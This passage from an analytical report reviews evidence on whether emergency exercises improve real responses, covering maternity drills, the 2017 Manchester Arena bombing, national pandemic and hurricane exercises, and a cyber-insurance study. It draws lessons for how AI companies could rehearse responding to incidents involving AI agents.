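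These findings may be compatible. A midwife can remember a manoeuvre but be off duty when a baby gets stuck, or be working beside a new colleague who never learned it. A unit's performance can therefore decline faster than the skills of the people it trained. Retesting only the original participants, whether all of them or just those who still work there, would miss this.

Nobody has established how often AI incident teams should repeat exercises. Three months is a reasonable starting interval for a short drill on a critical task, such as revoking an agent's credentials, because the drill takes little staff time and the tools change often. A company could then lengthen the interval if staff still perform well after six months. There is even less evidence on how often to repeat discussion exercises, because the studies that Prashanth and colleagues reviewed hardly tested retention.

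### What carries over to AI incidents

Some lessons about communication probably apply to any team under pressure. Papageorgiou and colleagues describe a study of 19 six-person maternity teams treating a simulated case of eclampsia, a pregnancy complication that causes seizures. Teams that gave the essential drug within ten minutes tended to declare the emergency aloud sooner and to use more "closed-loop" communication, in which the person receiving an instruction confirms it. A related analysis found no link between a team's efficiency and its members' knowledge or manual skill. These are only correlations, and from just 19 teams, but an AI company shouldn't assume that excellent engineers will work well as a team during an incident.

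Debriefs should carry over fairly well too, because they have helped in many kinds of work and take little time, about 18 minutes on average in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's review. However, a tabletop exercise gives participants less to review than a drill does, because they can examine only what they said they would do, not what they actually did.

The success with shoulder dystocia is harder to reproduce. Southmead recorded about 80 cases a year before training, enough for staff to keep practising on real patients and for researchers to see whether injuries fell. A company with one serious control incident a year would take more than 300 years to have as many cases as the hospital had in its first four-year period.

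Obstetricians also knew which manoeuvres worked, and the anatomy didn't change between the course and the birth. Incident teams often lack both advantages. Cutting off an agent's network access might contain one system but, in another, also cut off the logs that responders need. Drilling the wrong response until it becomes automatic could make a real incident worse. The closest equivalents to the obstetric manoeuvres are tasks that engineers can check in advance, such as revoking credentials, stopping every copy of an agent and reaching the person authorised to take those steps.

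## Manchester 2017: exercises held shortly before a real attack

In 2017, a suicide bomber attacked a concert at Manchester Arena two months after health staff had practised for a similar attack. Researchers can rarely study a real emergency that follows a similar rehearsal so closely. The hospitals used a plan they had just rehearsed, and it worked well. But the police, fire and ambulance services had held a large exercise a year before the attack that went badly, and some of the same things went wrong on the night of the bombing.

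### Exercises Elsa and Socrates

Both 2017 exercises used a new plan, still in draft, for distributing casualties among the hospitals of Greater Manchester. The plan set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take, so that ambulance controllers would not have to phone around for space.

Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop exercise held on 22 March 2017 for 108 healthcare staff, mainly commanders. In the scenario, two simultaneous incidents caused about 400 casualties, including children and people with burns.

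Exercise Socrates followed a week later and was part functional exercise, part drill. Its scenario was a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. Ambulance staff used the plan to choose a hospital for each simulated patient and sent the details ahead in real time. Hospital staff then practised deciding whom to treat first and how.

At 22:31 on 22 May, a man detonated a bomb in the City Room, a foyer of the Arena, as the audience was leaving. The bomb killed 22 people. Police later estimated that 237 survivors had physical injuries, according to the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), the public inquiry chaired by Sir John Saunders.

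The exercise was unusually similar to the real attack. Both involved a suicide bombing and well over 100 patients, and on the night of the attack the police wrongly believed that a gunman was on the loose, as in the Socrates scenario. Staff had also practised less than eight weeks earlier. If exercises ever improve a real response, they should have done so here, but a benefit in Manchester wouldn't show that an exercise helps with a less familiar emergency a year later.

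### What the survey found

Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff between August and December 2017. Prashanth and colleagues later counted the study as evidence on both behaviour and results. Of the 86 people who answered, 79 had responded to the Arena bombing and seven to attacks in London that year. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise, three of them in London, and the other 50 had not.

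The table shows some of the answers. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference between the groups.

| What staff rated | Exercised | Not exercised | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own training | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
| Their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.514 |
| Their organisation's command, control and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.858 |
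| Their organisation's internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 | 0.489 |
| Their organisation's external communication | 3.42 | 3.64 | 0.411 |

Skryabina and colleagues describe a four-point scale, but some averages exceed 4, so at least some questions must have used a longer scale.

The rating of personal training was the only significant difference in the 18 main comparisons. About one of the 18 could be expected to fall below the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by luck, but luck is an unlikely explanation for a p-value of 0.001. The difference is also fairly large, with an effect size of about 0.72, calculated from the published figures. But people who have recently spent a day in training have an obvious reason to rate their training more highly. Their answers show that they felt better prepared but don't show whether they performed better.

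The two groups rated their own performance nearly the same, but the survey was too small to rule out an effect of the exercises on performance. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 points in favour of staff who had not taken part in exercises to almost 0.5 points in favour of those who had. Skryabina and colleagues also suggest that the scale was too coarse to distinguish between experienced staff.

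Staff were also asked about their organisation's major incident plan. Of those who had taken part in an exercise, 89% said they understood how the plan's limitations would be addressed, compared with 62% of the others. They were also more likely to say that the response had revealed limitations in the plan (86% against 64%), which fits the idea that exercises help people notice faults. But 79% of each group said they had followed the plan during the response, which doesn't support the claim that exercised staff coordinated better because they stuck to plans they had practised.

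Survey participants also reported whether an exercise had made a difference to their ability to respond. Of the 28 who had attended Socrates, 24 (86%) said it had, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who had attended Elsa. Eight people had attended both exercises and count towards both percentages; five of them credited Socrates and three credited Elsa. Most of the gap therefore comes from people who attended only one exercise. Of these, 19 of the 20 who attended Socrates credited it, compared with two of the five who attended Elsa.

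These numbers are weak evidence that tabletop exercises are less useful. Elsa was mainly for commanders, but 70% of survey respondents had operational roles on the night. The survey also reached only 13 of Elsa's 108 participants. If Elsa led a commander to make a better decision, patients across the city could have benefited without any respondent crediting the exercise.

### How objective the evidence is

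Skryabina and colleagues used a survey and interviews to record what staff thought about their training and performance. They did not time anyone's work, check anyone's decisions or compare how patients fared under staff who had and had not taken part in an exercise. They conclude that the study provides "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response, but "objective" is hard to defend when, as they acknowledge, the data are self-reported. They also acknowledge that selection bias may have affected the survey.

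Selection bias could have arisen both when staff joined an exercise and when they answered the survey. Keener staff may have been more likely to attend, and one interviewee mentioned consultants who had wanted to take part. The two groups had similar experience, averaging 8.6 years for exercised staff and 9.4 for the others, but the study did not measure motivation. Staff who valued the exercises may also have been more willing to answer a survey about them. The researchers asked health organisations to pass on the survey link, so the response rate is unknown.

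Events other than the exercises may have made hospitals better prepared. The attack on Westminster Bridge in London took place on 22 March 2017, the same day as Exercise Elsa. *Lessons in planning from mass casualty events in UK*, by Moran, Webb and colleagues, lists it as the first of an unprecedented series of major incidents for the health service in England that year. Skryabina and colleagues knew of no other major preparedness work between the exercises and the bombing, but news of a real attack may have prompted hospital managers to prepare at least as much as a simulated one did. The attack would have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain why staff who took part in an exercise rated their training more highly, but it could explain some of the improvements that interviewees attributed to the exercises.

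Three of the five researchers worked in Public Health England's emergency response department at the time of the exercises, though not in the teams that ran them. Their wording therefore warrants some caution, but their paper reports the unfavourable comparisons in full.

The survey could have missed a real benefit of the exercises, because staff who attended may have shown their colleagues what to do. Interviewees said that colleagues who had missed the exercises were glad to work beside people who had attended. Such help could have improved everyone's performance without creating a gap between the groups. A better plan for distributing patients would also help both groups. Researchers at an AI company would have the same difficulty if they compared engineers who worked on the same incident, some of whom had attended an exercise. They could compare whole companies instead, but then they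 would have to deal with confounding.

### The plan the hospitals had practised

The interviews are more persuasive than the ratings because staff linked specific decisions to specific moments in the exercises. Skryabina and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had responded to the bombing, 13 of whom had attended at least one of the exercises.

The most important decision was to use the draft casualty plan. Before the exercises, some staff had worried that it would send hospitals more patients than they could treat. In Socrates, hospitals appeared able to cope with the planned numbers for the first two hours. One interviewee said commanders would not have chosen the plan on the night without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. Another said ambulance control didn't have to phone hospitals to ask whether they could take ten patients, because the hospitals already knew ten were coming.

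Other changes were smaller. During the exercise, staff had found problems with the blood supply, which they fixed before the attack. One hospital moved patients through in a single direction and kept injured parents with their children. An interviewee who helped decide which patients went to surgery reserved operating-theatre space for people with head injuries, and was certain the exercise had changed that decision. Fixing the blood supply is a good example of diagnosis, while the decision about theatre space came from practice.

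Interviewees said that some of these changes saved lives. They may be right, but there is no way to check this from the study. They gave their accounts more than four months after the attack, when they knew how the night had turned out and how closely it had resembled the exercise. One of them also could not say whether the training would still have helped six months after the exercise. This person panicked for the first couple of minutes, then found a card listing the role's tasks and fell back on the training.

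Better evidence that the casualty plan worked comes from outside the study. In *Healthcare system impacts of the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing*, Dark, Smith and colleagues (2021) used a national registry to follow 153 patients who went to hospital after the attack. Within six hours, 138 of them had reached 11 hospitals in the regional trauma network. About half of the 153 went to a major trauma centre. Their median injury score was 7.5, compared with 1 for the whole group (a higher score means worse injuries), which is what we would expect if ambulances took the most badly hurt people to the best-equipped hospitals. Dark and colleagues concluded that staff had carried out the rehearsed plan effectively.

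The registry also shows that 98% of these patients were alive 30 days later, but this is weak evidence about the plan's effect, because at least half had only minor injuries and the registry leaves out people who died at the scene.

Saunders also accepted that the plan worked well. He wrote that casualties went to the hospitals best equipped for their injuries, where staff were waiting, but he was concerned about how long they took to get there. One young woman, who later needed a 14-hour operation, waited two hours on the floor of the railway station beside the Arena. Dark and colleagues published their findings alongside objections from a survivor, who described an ambulance crew that did not know which hospital to drive to. One account can't show how often this happened, but the plan evidently did not reach every crew.

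There is therefore fairly good evidence that the exercises helped with one part of the response. They gave commanders the confidence to use a plan that appears to have got patients to suitable hospitals. Nobody can say how much worse the old arrangements would have been. We also can't separate the effects of Elsa and Socrates, because they used the same plan a week apart, though interviewees gave most of the credit to Socrates.

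### What went wrong in Exercise Winchester Accord

On 10 May 2016, the emergency services rehearsed an attack by suicide bombers and gunmen in a live exercise called Winchester Accord. It took place at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre near Manchester. Much of the exercise depended on the police force duty officer, the inspector who coordinates the first stage of the response to an attack.

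The inquiry heard that treatment teams took more than two hours to deploy in the exercise because of serious command and communication problems. In a debrief quoted in the BBC's *Manchester Arena attack*, the ambulance service warned that the delay would "unequivocally" have caused unnecessary deaths in a real attack. *Manchester Arena inquiry* (Dearden, 2021) reports that firefighters arrived an hour and a half late. Rayo's *Something went wrong with emergency response to arena attack, inquiry told* reports that the emergency services had also been unable to contact the duty officer.

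| | Winchester Accord, May 2016 | Arena attack, May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Force duty officer | Overwhelmed, particularly in the early stages | Overburdened, and hard to reach by phone within 26 minutes |
| Contact between services | Other services could not reach the duty officer | Police did not tell the other services that they had declared a terrorist gun attack |
| Medical help | Treatment teams took more than two hours to deploy | Only one paramedic in the City Room in the first 44 minutes |
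| Fire service | 90 minutes late | More than two hours late |

Witnesses and lawyers described the delays in the exercise to the inquiry. Saunders himself found that the duty officer in Winchester Accord had been overwhelmed too, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022). He called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to plan a robust response to a similar attack. In his conclusions on the emergency response, he wrote more generally that similar problems had occurred in exercises and on the night.

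The two communication failures may not have had the same cause. On the night, the duty officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, correctly declared Operation Plato, the prearranged response to a marauding armed terrorist, but did not tell the fire and ambulance services. Saunders concluded that Sexton had overlooked this because he had too much to do. Sexton denied being overwhelmed and told the inquiry that he had deliberately withheld the information because he feared the other services would then refuse to send key responders into the City Room. If that is true, a lighter workload would not have prevented this failure. Saunders heard the evidence at length and rejected Sexton's explanation, so overload remains the more likely cause.

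Saunders concluded that one of the people who died, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the emergency response had been better, and that there was a remote possibility of saving another, Saffie-Rose Roussos. He was judging the response as a whole, so his conclusions don't show that relieving the duty officer of some of his tasks would have been enough to save either of them.

Police firearms officers reached the City Room quickly and established that there was no gunman. Saunders does not attribute their speed to any exercise, though practice may have helped them.

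### Why people knew about the problem but did not fix it

Winchester Accord was one of several warnings. In July 2016, Exercise Sherman simulated an attack in the City Room itself, The Independent reported from the opening of the inquiry. *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021) reports that, six months before the bombing, the police inspectorate told the force it relied too heavily on the duty officer. In Hawk River, a tabletop exercise in March 2017, the officer responsible for declaring a terrorist attack said there would be no time to give fire and ambulance crews a "running commentary".

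Hawk River shows that a tabletop exercise can find a serious fault. The officer said that the phone calls would be overwhelming, so nobody had to make real ones to discover the problem. The police then had about two months to act, roughly as long as the hospitals had after Elsa and Socrates, but the police had known about the risk for much longer.

Saunders gave two general reasons why the emergency services did not learn from past mistakes. Their debriefs were less effective than they could have been, and they did not always correct the shortcomings they had identified. The evidence includes examples of both. Days after Winchester Accord, a fire service manager named John Fletcher emailed a police officer to suggest a one-day course on what each service could do, which he hoped would stop the same lessons from emerging in exercise after exercise. June Roby, a retired inspector who had devised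 part of Winchester Accord, told the inquiry that she knew a better plan was needed but that arranging one was "way above my pay grade". She had not known how long the delay in the exercise was. Another witness, Mr Thompson, said nobody had told him about the exercise's communication problems.

After the inquiry reported in November 2022, Greater Manchester Police admitted that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises, and that doing so could have reduced the burden on the duty officer. This admission is stronger evidence than the remarks of lawyers for bereaved families, because an organisation has little reason to exaggerate its own failure.

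The exercises also had gaps. Roby told Saunders that nobody had ever fully tested the duty officer's role. Deka Chambers' *Preventing and Responding to Terrorism* (2022), a barristers' summary of the inquiry's findings, lists a failure to involve control rooms in exercises. On the night, the control rooms had no shared radio channel for speaking directly to each other, one of the 12 key failures listed in Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*. Exercises that left out the control rooms were unlikely to expose this. Saunders also found that many of the non-specialists who responded to the bombing knew little or nothing about the plans, and he recommended that ordinary ambulance crews join exercises with the other services.

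The hospitals may have learned more partly because their faults were easier to fix. An interviewee described the problems the hospitals had corrected as basic, and staff could often fix them within their own departments. Reducing the force duty officer's workload required senior police officers to reassign tasks and rewrite plans, and the force had three different versions of its plan for Operation Plato alone. Skryabina and colleagues noticed a similar limit in the health service, where staff had clearly changed their own practices but there was less sign that organisations had questioned the assumptions and policies behind them.

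An AI company could easily repeat the police's mistake. Suppose the engineer on call has to stop an agent, preserve its logs, brief executives and phone the owner of a server the agent has damaged. A tabletop exercise might show within an hour that this is too much for one person. The company would still have to hire or train a second person, and the engineer who ran the exercise probably can't authorise that.

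Judging exercises by what an inquiry finds after a disaster risks hindsight bias. Investigators look for warnings that somebody ignored, and they will usually find some. They have less reason to record faults that an exercise revealed and somebody then fixed, because those faults caused no trouble on the night of the attack. The Manchester evidence therefore can't show what share of the faults found in exercises get fixed, but it does show that an organisation can run several exercises, find the same serious fault more than once and still not fix it.

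Saunders recommended national and local systems to record the lessons of joint exercises and ensure that changes follow. He also asked the authorities to consider regular "high-fidelity" training, in which responders experience the stress and pace of an attack without notice. According to Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *GMFRS improvements since 2017*, the region held Exercise Socrates 2 in September 2018 to check that its organisations had learned the lessons of the bombing. As a tabletop exercise, it could test whether commanders knew the revised plans, but not whether they could reach the force duty officer on a busy night.

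## National exercises that foresaw a hurricane or a pandemic

Governments rehearse for disasters far larger than the Manchester bombing, and several have held an exercise months or years before a disaster that closely resembled the scenario. These exercises have failed to help in three ways. Some used the wrong scenario, so officials prepared for influenza and then faced a coronavirus. In others, officials found a fault but nobody fixed it. Sometimes officials began the right fix, but the disaster came before they finished.

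The table covers five exercises. The gap runs to Hurricane Katrina in August 2005 or to January 2020, when COVID-19 reached all three countries.

| Exercise | Scenario | Gap before the disaster | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam, US, July 2004 | Slow-moving hurricane hits New Orleans | 13 months | Right action, too late |
| Alice, England, February 2016 | 50 cases of MERS, a coronavirus disease | Almost four years | Nobody completed the most relevant actions |
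| Cygnus, UK, October 2016 | Severe influenza pandemic | Three years and three months | Wrong scenario, and most lessons still incomplete |
| Crimson Contagion, US, January to August 2019 | Influenza pandemic that starts in China | Five months | Little action, and little time for it |
| Unknown-disease exercise, South Korea, December 2019 | New form of pneumonia from China | Five weeks | None evident |

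### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

Efforts to get federal help with a hurricane plan for New Orleans began in 1999, because a major storm would clearly overwhelm state and local agencies. FEMA did not provide funding until 2004. That July, federal, state and local officials worked through the effects of "Hurricane Pam", a fictional Category 3 storm. They used the scenario to write a plan, whereas most exercises test an existing one. The first drafts appeared in early 2005.

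Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. The US Senate committee that investigated the response concluded in *Hurricane Katrina* that the Pam exercise had foreshadowed most of the storm's impacts. FEMA staff had warned in internal slides that Katrina could be worse than Pam. The plans were still incomplete, but some officials used ideas from the drafts, with some success in critical parts of the response.

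Pam is the clearest case of the right action coming too late, and most of the delay came before the exercise. If FEMA had funded the project in 2000, officials would have had about five years to finish the plans instead of 13 months.

The committee also found that officials had ignored many of Pam's warnings, so lack of time was only part of the explanation. In January 2006 it held a hearing, the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-403*, on the exercise and the lessons that "with such terrible consequences went unlearned". Better emergency plans would also have had limits, because engineers had not built the levees protecting the city to withstand the most severe hurricanes.

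### Exercise Alice

MERS is a coronavirus disease that had killed more than a third of its known patients by early 2016. On 15 February that year, 32 people from English health organisations attended Exercise Alice, a one-day tabletop exercise about a MERS outbreak. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016), the scenario began with three travellers who fell ill after returning from Saudi Arabia and grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

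Participants identified 12 actions. Three look important after COVID-19: a plan for scaling up a laboratory test, a briefing on South Korea's large MERS outbreak of 2015, and a comparison of compulsory quarantine with voluntary self-isolation. All 21 people who returned feedback forms agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim.

The health department was responsible for assigning the actions but assigned none, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024). The department's most senior official told the Inquiry that staff had only partly completed some actions. Nobody finished the South Korea briefing or the quarantine plan, and the department paused its work on East Asian quarantine methods when it reviewed its workload. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of the Asian response might have let it start building testing systems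 earlier.

The UK Health Security Agency, which took over Public Health England's work on infectious diseases, gave a more favourable account in a letter, *Freedom of Information requests* (2022). It said that four of the 12 actions had been outside its predecessor's remit, and listed guidance, procedures or data systems that addressed most of the others. According to the letter, when a patient brought MERS into the country in August 2018, staff used the new laboratory procedure and tested protocols developed after Alice. The agency described that response as successful.

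The two accounts conflict on laboratory capacity. The agency wrote that staff had thoroughly rehearsed how to scale it up, but Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England until August 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody had taken steps before the pandemic to expand it for a surge. They may have had different scales in mind, since Selbie said his organisation called an outbreak of a few hundred cases "large scale". The procedures worked for one traveller and might have worked for 300, but they were not much help with a pandemic.

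Staff therefore seem to have acted on Alice in part, doing the work that prepared them for a small outbreak but leaving unfinished much of what would have helped with a large one.

### Exercise Cygnus

Cygnus, held from 18 to 20 October 2016, was much larger. It was a functional exercise, although the organisers called it a "command post exercise". More than 950 people took part, mostly from their usual workplaces, according to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020). They phoned and emailed each other in real time, and ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. In the scenario, up to half the population caught influenza and between 200,000 and 400,000 people died.

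The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the UK's plans, policies and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed. Local officials doubted that social care services could take the patients that hospitals intended to discharge, and several areas struggled with the number of deaths.

In March 2017 the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work, which included drafting emergency legislation and planning for extra demand on hospitals and care homes. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he found the board's existence reassuring. But the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete by June 2020, according to the Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. The board had finished the draft legislation and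 some of the work on managing deaths, but not the planning for hospitals and social care.

Officials blamed the delay on competing work, especially Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Yellowhammer can't explain the whole delay, because the board's original deadline was early 2018 and the Inquiry concluded that it would have finished late in any case. Two former ministers argued, perhaps rightly, that the Yellowhammer preparations also helped with COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and built up its stocks of medicines.

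Cygnus also gave participants no practice at stopping an outbreak early, because it began in the seventh week of an influenza outbreak, when the disease was already widespread. The UK government's summary of the exercise, *Annex A*, confirms that the organisers did not design Cygnus to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways to prevent widespread transmission. Alice did cover quarantine and contact tracing, but only for a few hundred people. The Inquiry found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had considered the two exercises together and asked how the UK might stop a new disease capable of causing a pandemic.

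Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency-planning secretariat, told the Inquiry that the secretariat lacked the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. The Inquiry accepted that no government can foresee everything, but judged that SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. It called leaving such a scenario out of the national risk assessments a "fundamental error".

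Hammond's objection is reasonable if every scenario needs its own three-day exercise with 950 people, but participants in Cygnus could have spent an hour asking what they would do differently if the disease were not influenza, or if they had detected it in the first week. An AI company whose staff have rehearsed only for a human hacker could ask a similar question about an AI agent its own engineers had started.

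Planning for the wrong scenario and failing to finish the work probably harmed different parts of the response. Implementing all 22 lessons should have left hospitals and care homes better prepared, but it would not have given the UK a system for mass testing and contact tracing, which none of its exercises had tested. The Inquiry concluded that the UK would have been "far better prepared" if it had properly acted on past exercises. This conclusion is most convincing for social care and harder to judge for contact tracing, although participants in Exercise Shipshape had stressed the importance of contact tracing in 2003, after the first British case of SARS.

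### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of pandemic influenza exercises in 2019. A presentation by the City of Chicago (2019) lists an internal tabletop exercise in January, another for Chicago and Illinois in April, a federal seminar in May and a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August. In the scenario, tourists spread a new influenza virus from China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

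The main findings in a draft of HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* (2020) were that the federal government lacked sufficient sources of funding for a severe influenza pandemic and that federal plans did not set out how the government should organise itself when HHS was in charge. It was also unclear whether states could redirect existing federal grants to the response.

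None of these problems was specific to influenza. The response to a new coronavirus would also require money and someone in charge, so the choice of virus mattered less than it did in Cygnus. HuffPost, relaying an investigation by The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. This journalistic assessment is weaker evidence than the lesson-by-lesson record for Cygnus.

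The administration also had very little time. The final version of HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, the month COVID-19 reached the United States. New funding could easily have taken longer than the five months between the functional exercise and the outbreak. Officials should have been able to decide more quickly how to organise the government under HHS, because they could have started in August without waiting for the final report. They therefore failed to act, but the exercise also came too late for some of the fixes.

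### South Korea's December 2019 exercise

On 17 December 2019, about two dozen South Korean specialists discussed a scenario in which a family developed pneumonia after a trip to China and the disease spread to their colleagues and to medical staff. Five weeks later, South Korea had its first suspected case of COVID-19, and it then built up large-scale testing faster than other countries.

The claim that the exercise made the difference comes from a Reuters story of March 2020. In the version in The Japan Times (2020), "one of the experts involved" said that the exercise led directly to tools that the country used against the virus. The story also relied on an undisclosed government document. According to the version published by RNZ, the document described how the specialists developed testing techniques and a procedure for identifying the pathogen, and how officials used these on 20 January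 for the first suspected patient. Officials did credit the exercise, but they had run it themselves, and outsiders could not check the document.

The one-day exercise in December 2019 also deserves less credit than it gets in this story, because South Korea already had the basic approach. Its disease-control agency had created a laboratory task force for unknown diseases in 2018. The task force grouped such diseases into five syndromes, designed a diagnostic procedure for each, and spent more than a year preparing an exercise about a new coronavirus. Participants in the exercise discussed how to investigate cases, handle samples, rule out known causes and sequence the pathogen's genes, and they may have improved the procedures.

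After the 2015 MERS outbreak, South Korea also changed much more than its exercises. The UK Inquiry heard that it added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. The Japan Times (2022) describes the December session as one of a series of quarterly tabletop exercises within this wider overhaul.

A comparison with the UK suggests that laboratory capacity mattered more than having a test early. The UK also developed a reliable test in January 2020, but it lacked coordinated laboratory capacity and had halted widespread community testing by March, according to *UK Covid Inquiry*, a Hits Radio news report on the Inquiry's November 2026 findings. The December exercise may have saved South Korea some days in developing a test and identifying cases, but it could not have produced a national laboratory network in five weeks.

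South Korea is the best example in this section of a government that rehearsed the right scenario and also built the capacity to respond. But nobody can separate the effect of the exercise from the effect of the laboratories, or from officials' experience of a real MERS outbreak.

### Why these cases can't give a success rate

These five exercises are well known because of what happened afterwards, so counting four of them as failures would not show that national exercises succeed 20% of the time. Suppose ten agencies each face a disaster they had rehearsed. Seven respond well, and nobody holds an inquiry. The other three respond badly, and inquiries find that each had neglected a warning from its exercise. Someone who read only the inquiry reports would see three failures out of three, although seven of the ten agencies responded well.

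The procedures developed after Alice apparently worked when a MERS case was imported in August 2018. This success is far less well known than the actions that nobody completed, and the evidence for it is a few lines in a letter that the agency wrote in reply to a freedom of information request.

Selective reporting can also make exercises look more effective than they are. A government that handled an epidemic well has reason to publicise the exercise it held beforehand, and a journalist has a good story if the scenario came true within weeks. Countries that held similar exercises and then responded badly have less reason to mention them.

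A smooth response may also owe more to luck than to preparation. The 2009 influenza pandemic turned out to be fairly mild, and an official review called the UK's response "proportionate and effective". The Inquiry later concluded that the experience had given the UK government a false sense of security.

Another problem is that hindsight makes the important findings easy to pick out. The summary of the Alice report gives four "main actions": a training video on protective equipment, the quarantine plan, a plan for taking samples in the community, and better communication with NHS staff. The briefing on South Korea and the plan to expand laboratory testing now seem among the most farsighted, but they appear afterwards in a list of other actions.

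The testing action was also narrower than it now appears. It concerned serology, which looks for antibodies in blood and mainly shows who has already had an infection. The Inquiry calls it a "diagnostic test procedure", which sounds much closer to the mass testing that the UK needed in 2020. That description has some basis, because participants had discussed expanding diagnostic tools. Ben Dyson, giving evidence about the health department's preparations to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), accepted that Alice had identified a need for more testing capacity. He added that the report contained nothing about testing on an industrial scale.

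The number of exercises adds to the problem. The Inquiry's timeline shows 13 major UK exercises between 2003 and 2018. If each produced a dozen recommendations, officials would have had more than 150 to choose from, and some would have looked prophetic after almost any epidemic.

Officials neglected the findings of Cygnus, and they did not need to know that COVID-19 was coming to see that the work was late. The organisers had stated the exercise's central conclusion plainly in their report, and the government had accepted enough of it to create a board. Similar warnings had recurred for more than a decade.

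### What Exercise Pegasus changed

The UK held its next big pandemic exercise, Pegasus, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. In a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government called it the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history. Thousands of people took part, from every government department, the devolved governments and local emergency-planning groups.

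The design addressed several criticisms of Cygnus. The disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), so participants could not simply follow an influenza plan. The three days covered the disease's emergence, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the damage, whereas Cygnus had begun in the seventh week of its pandemic. The government also planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

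Before Pegasus, local groups could raise problems in a tabletop exercise called Solaris. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that feedback from 17 of them mentioned inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, and that the organisers planned to use the feedback in designing Pegasus. Only eight such groups had taken part in Cygnus.

The exercise has already influenced policy, at least on paper. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in 2026, draws on early findings from Pegasus and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy, which the organisers of Cygnus had suggested reviewing nine years earlier. National Health Executive reports that the new strategy includes draft legislation for pandemics of any kind, better services for mass testing and contact tracing, and larger stocks of laboratory chemicals.

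It is hard to tell which of these changes came from Pegasus, because the strategy also draws on the pandemic and on the Inquiry. More than a year before the exercise, the Inquiry had called for a testing and tracing system that could expand quickly. The improvements are still mostly plans. The government intends to build up its capabilities between now and 2030, and according to its guide to implementing the strategy in England, the strategy does not set out how the government would respond to a pandemic.

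Outsiders can't yet judge what went wrong in Pegasus, because the full report appears not to have come out by early December. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government would publish its findings "this winter", after the recovery phase (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The Inquiry had recommended publishing a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. The report was due by the end of January 2026 if the three months are counted from the last of the three days in 2025, or by about the end of November if they are counted from a recovery phase held in the summer. A later report can still be useful, but local groups can't fix their own plans until they know which faults the exercise exposed, and another outbreak could start before the report is published.

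## Cyber exercises: insurance claims, breach costs and attacked organisations

Cyberattacks are common enough that analysts can compare thousands of organisations that do and don't hold exercises, which isn't possible for bombings or pandemics. Organisations that hold exercises have slightly fewer serious incidents, but the difference is so small that better security monitoring could explain it. Reviews of individual attacks are more useful for learning what rehearsal can improve. They also trace much of the damage to faults that existed before anyone had to respond.

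### The Marsh McLennan study

Marsh McLennan, which sells insurance broking and risk advice, announced in August 2025 that organisations that regularly hold tabletop exercises and breach drills were 13% less likely to have a "material cyber event" than those that don't. According to the announcement, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), analysts compared organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with records of insurance claims. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) describes the sample as "thousands of organizations".

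If 8 in 100 organisations have a material event each year, a 13% reduction would bring this down to about 7 in 100. The announcement gives neither the exact sample size nor a margin of error, so readers can't tell whether chance could explain this gap. If 5,000 organisations took part and half of them held exercises, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0.5 percentage points in favour of organisations without exercises to 2.5 points in favour of those with them. With 20,000 organisations, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

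Marsh McLennan also ranked 12 types of security measure by how strongly they predicted fewer breach claims. Response planning came fifth, behind network hardening (replacing weak default settings with secure ones), software that detects attacks on individual computers, logging and monitoring, and staff training with simulated phishing emails. In the original version of the announcement, Marsh McLennan ranked response planning fourth and did not list hardening above it. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) put response planning at the top. These differences are a reason not to read much into the exact rank.

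Response planning also covers more than exercises. According to Risk & Insurance, the organisations with better outcomes held regular tabletop exercises and kept contracts with specialist firms for emergency help. Help Net Security adds red-team tests, in which people attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. The 13% figure combines tabletop exercises with drills, so it can't show whether one works better.

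### Why would exercises prevent breaches?

People mostly hold these exercises to prepare for what happens after an attacker gets in, but the study measured whether a material event occurred, not how well anyone handled it. A company that expelled an intruder in a day and one that took a month could both count as having had one event.

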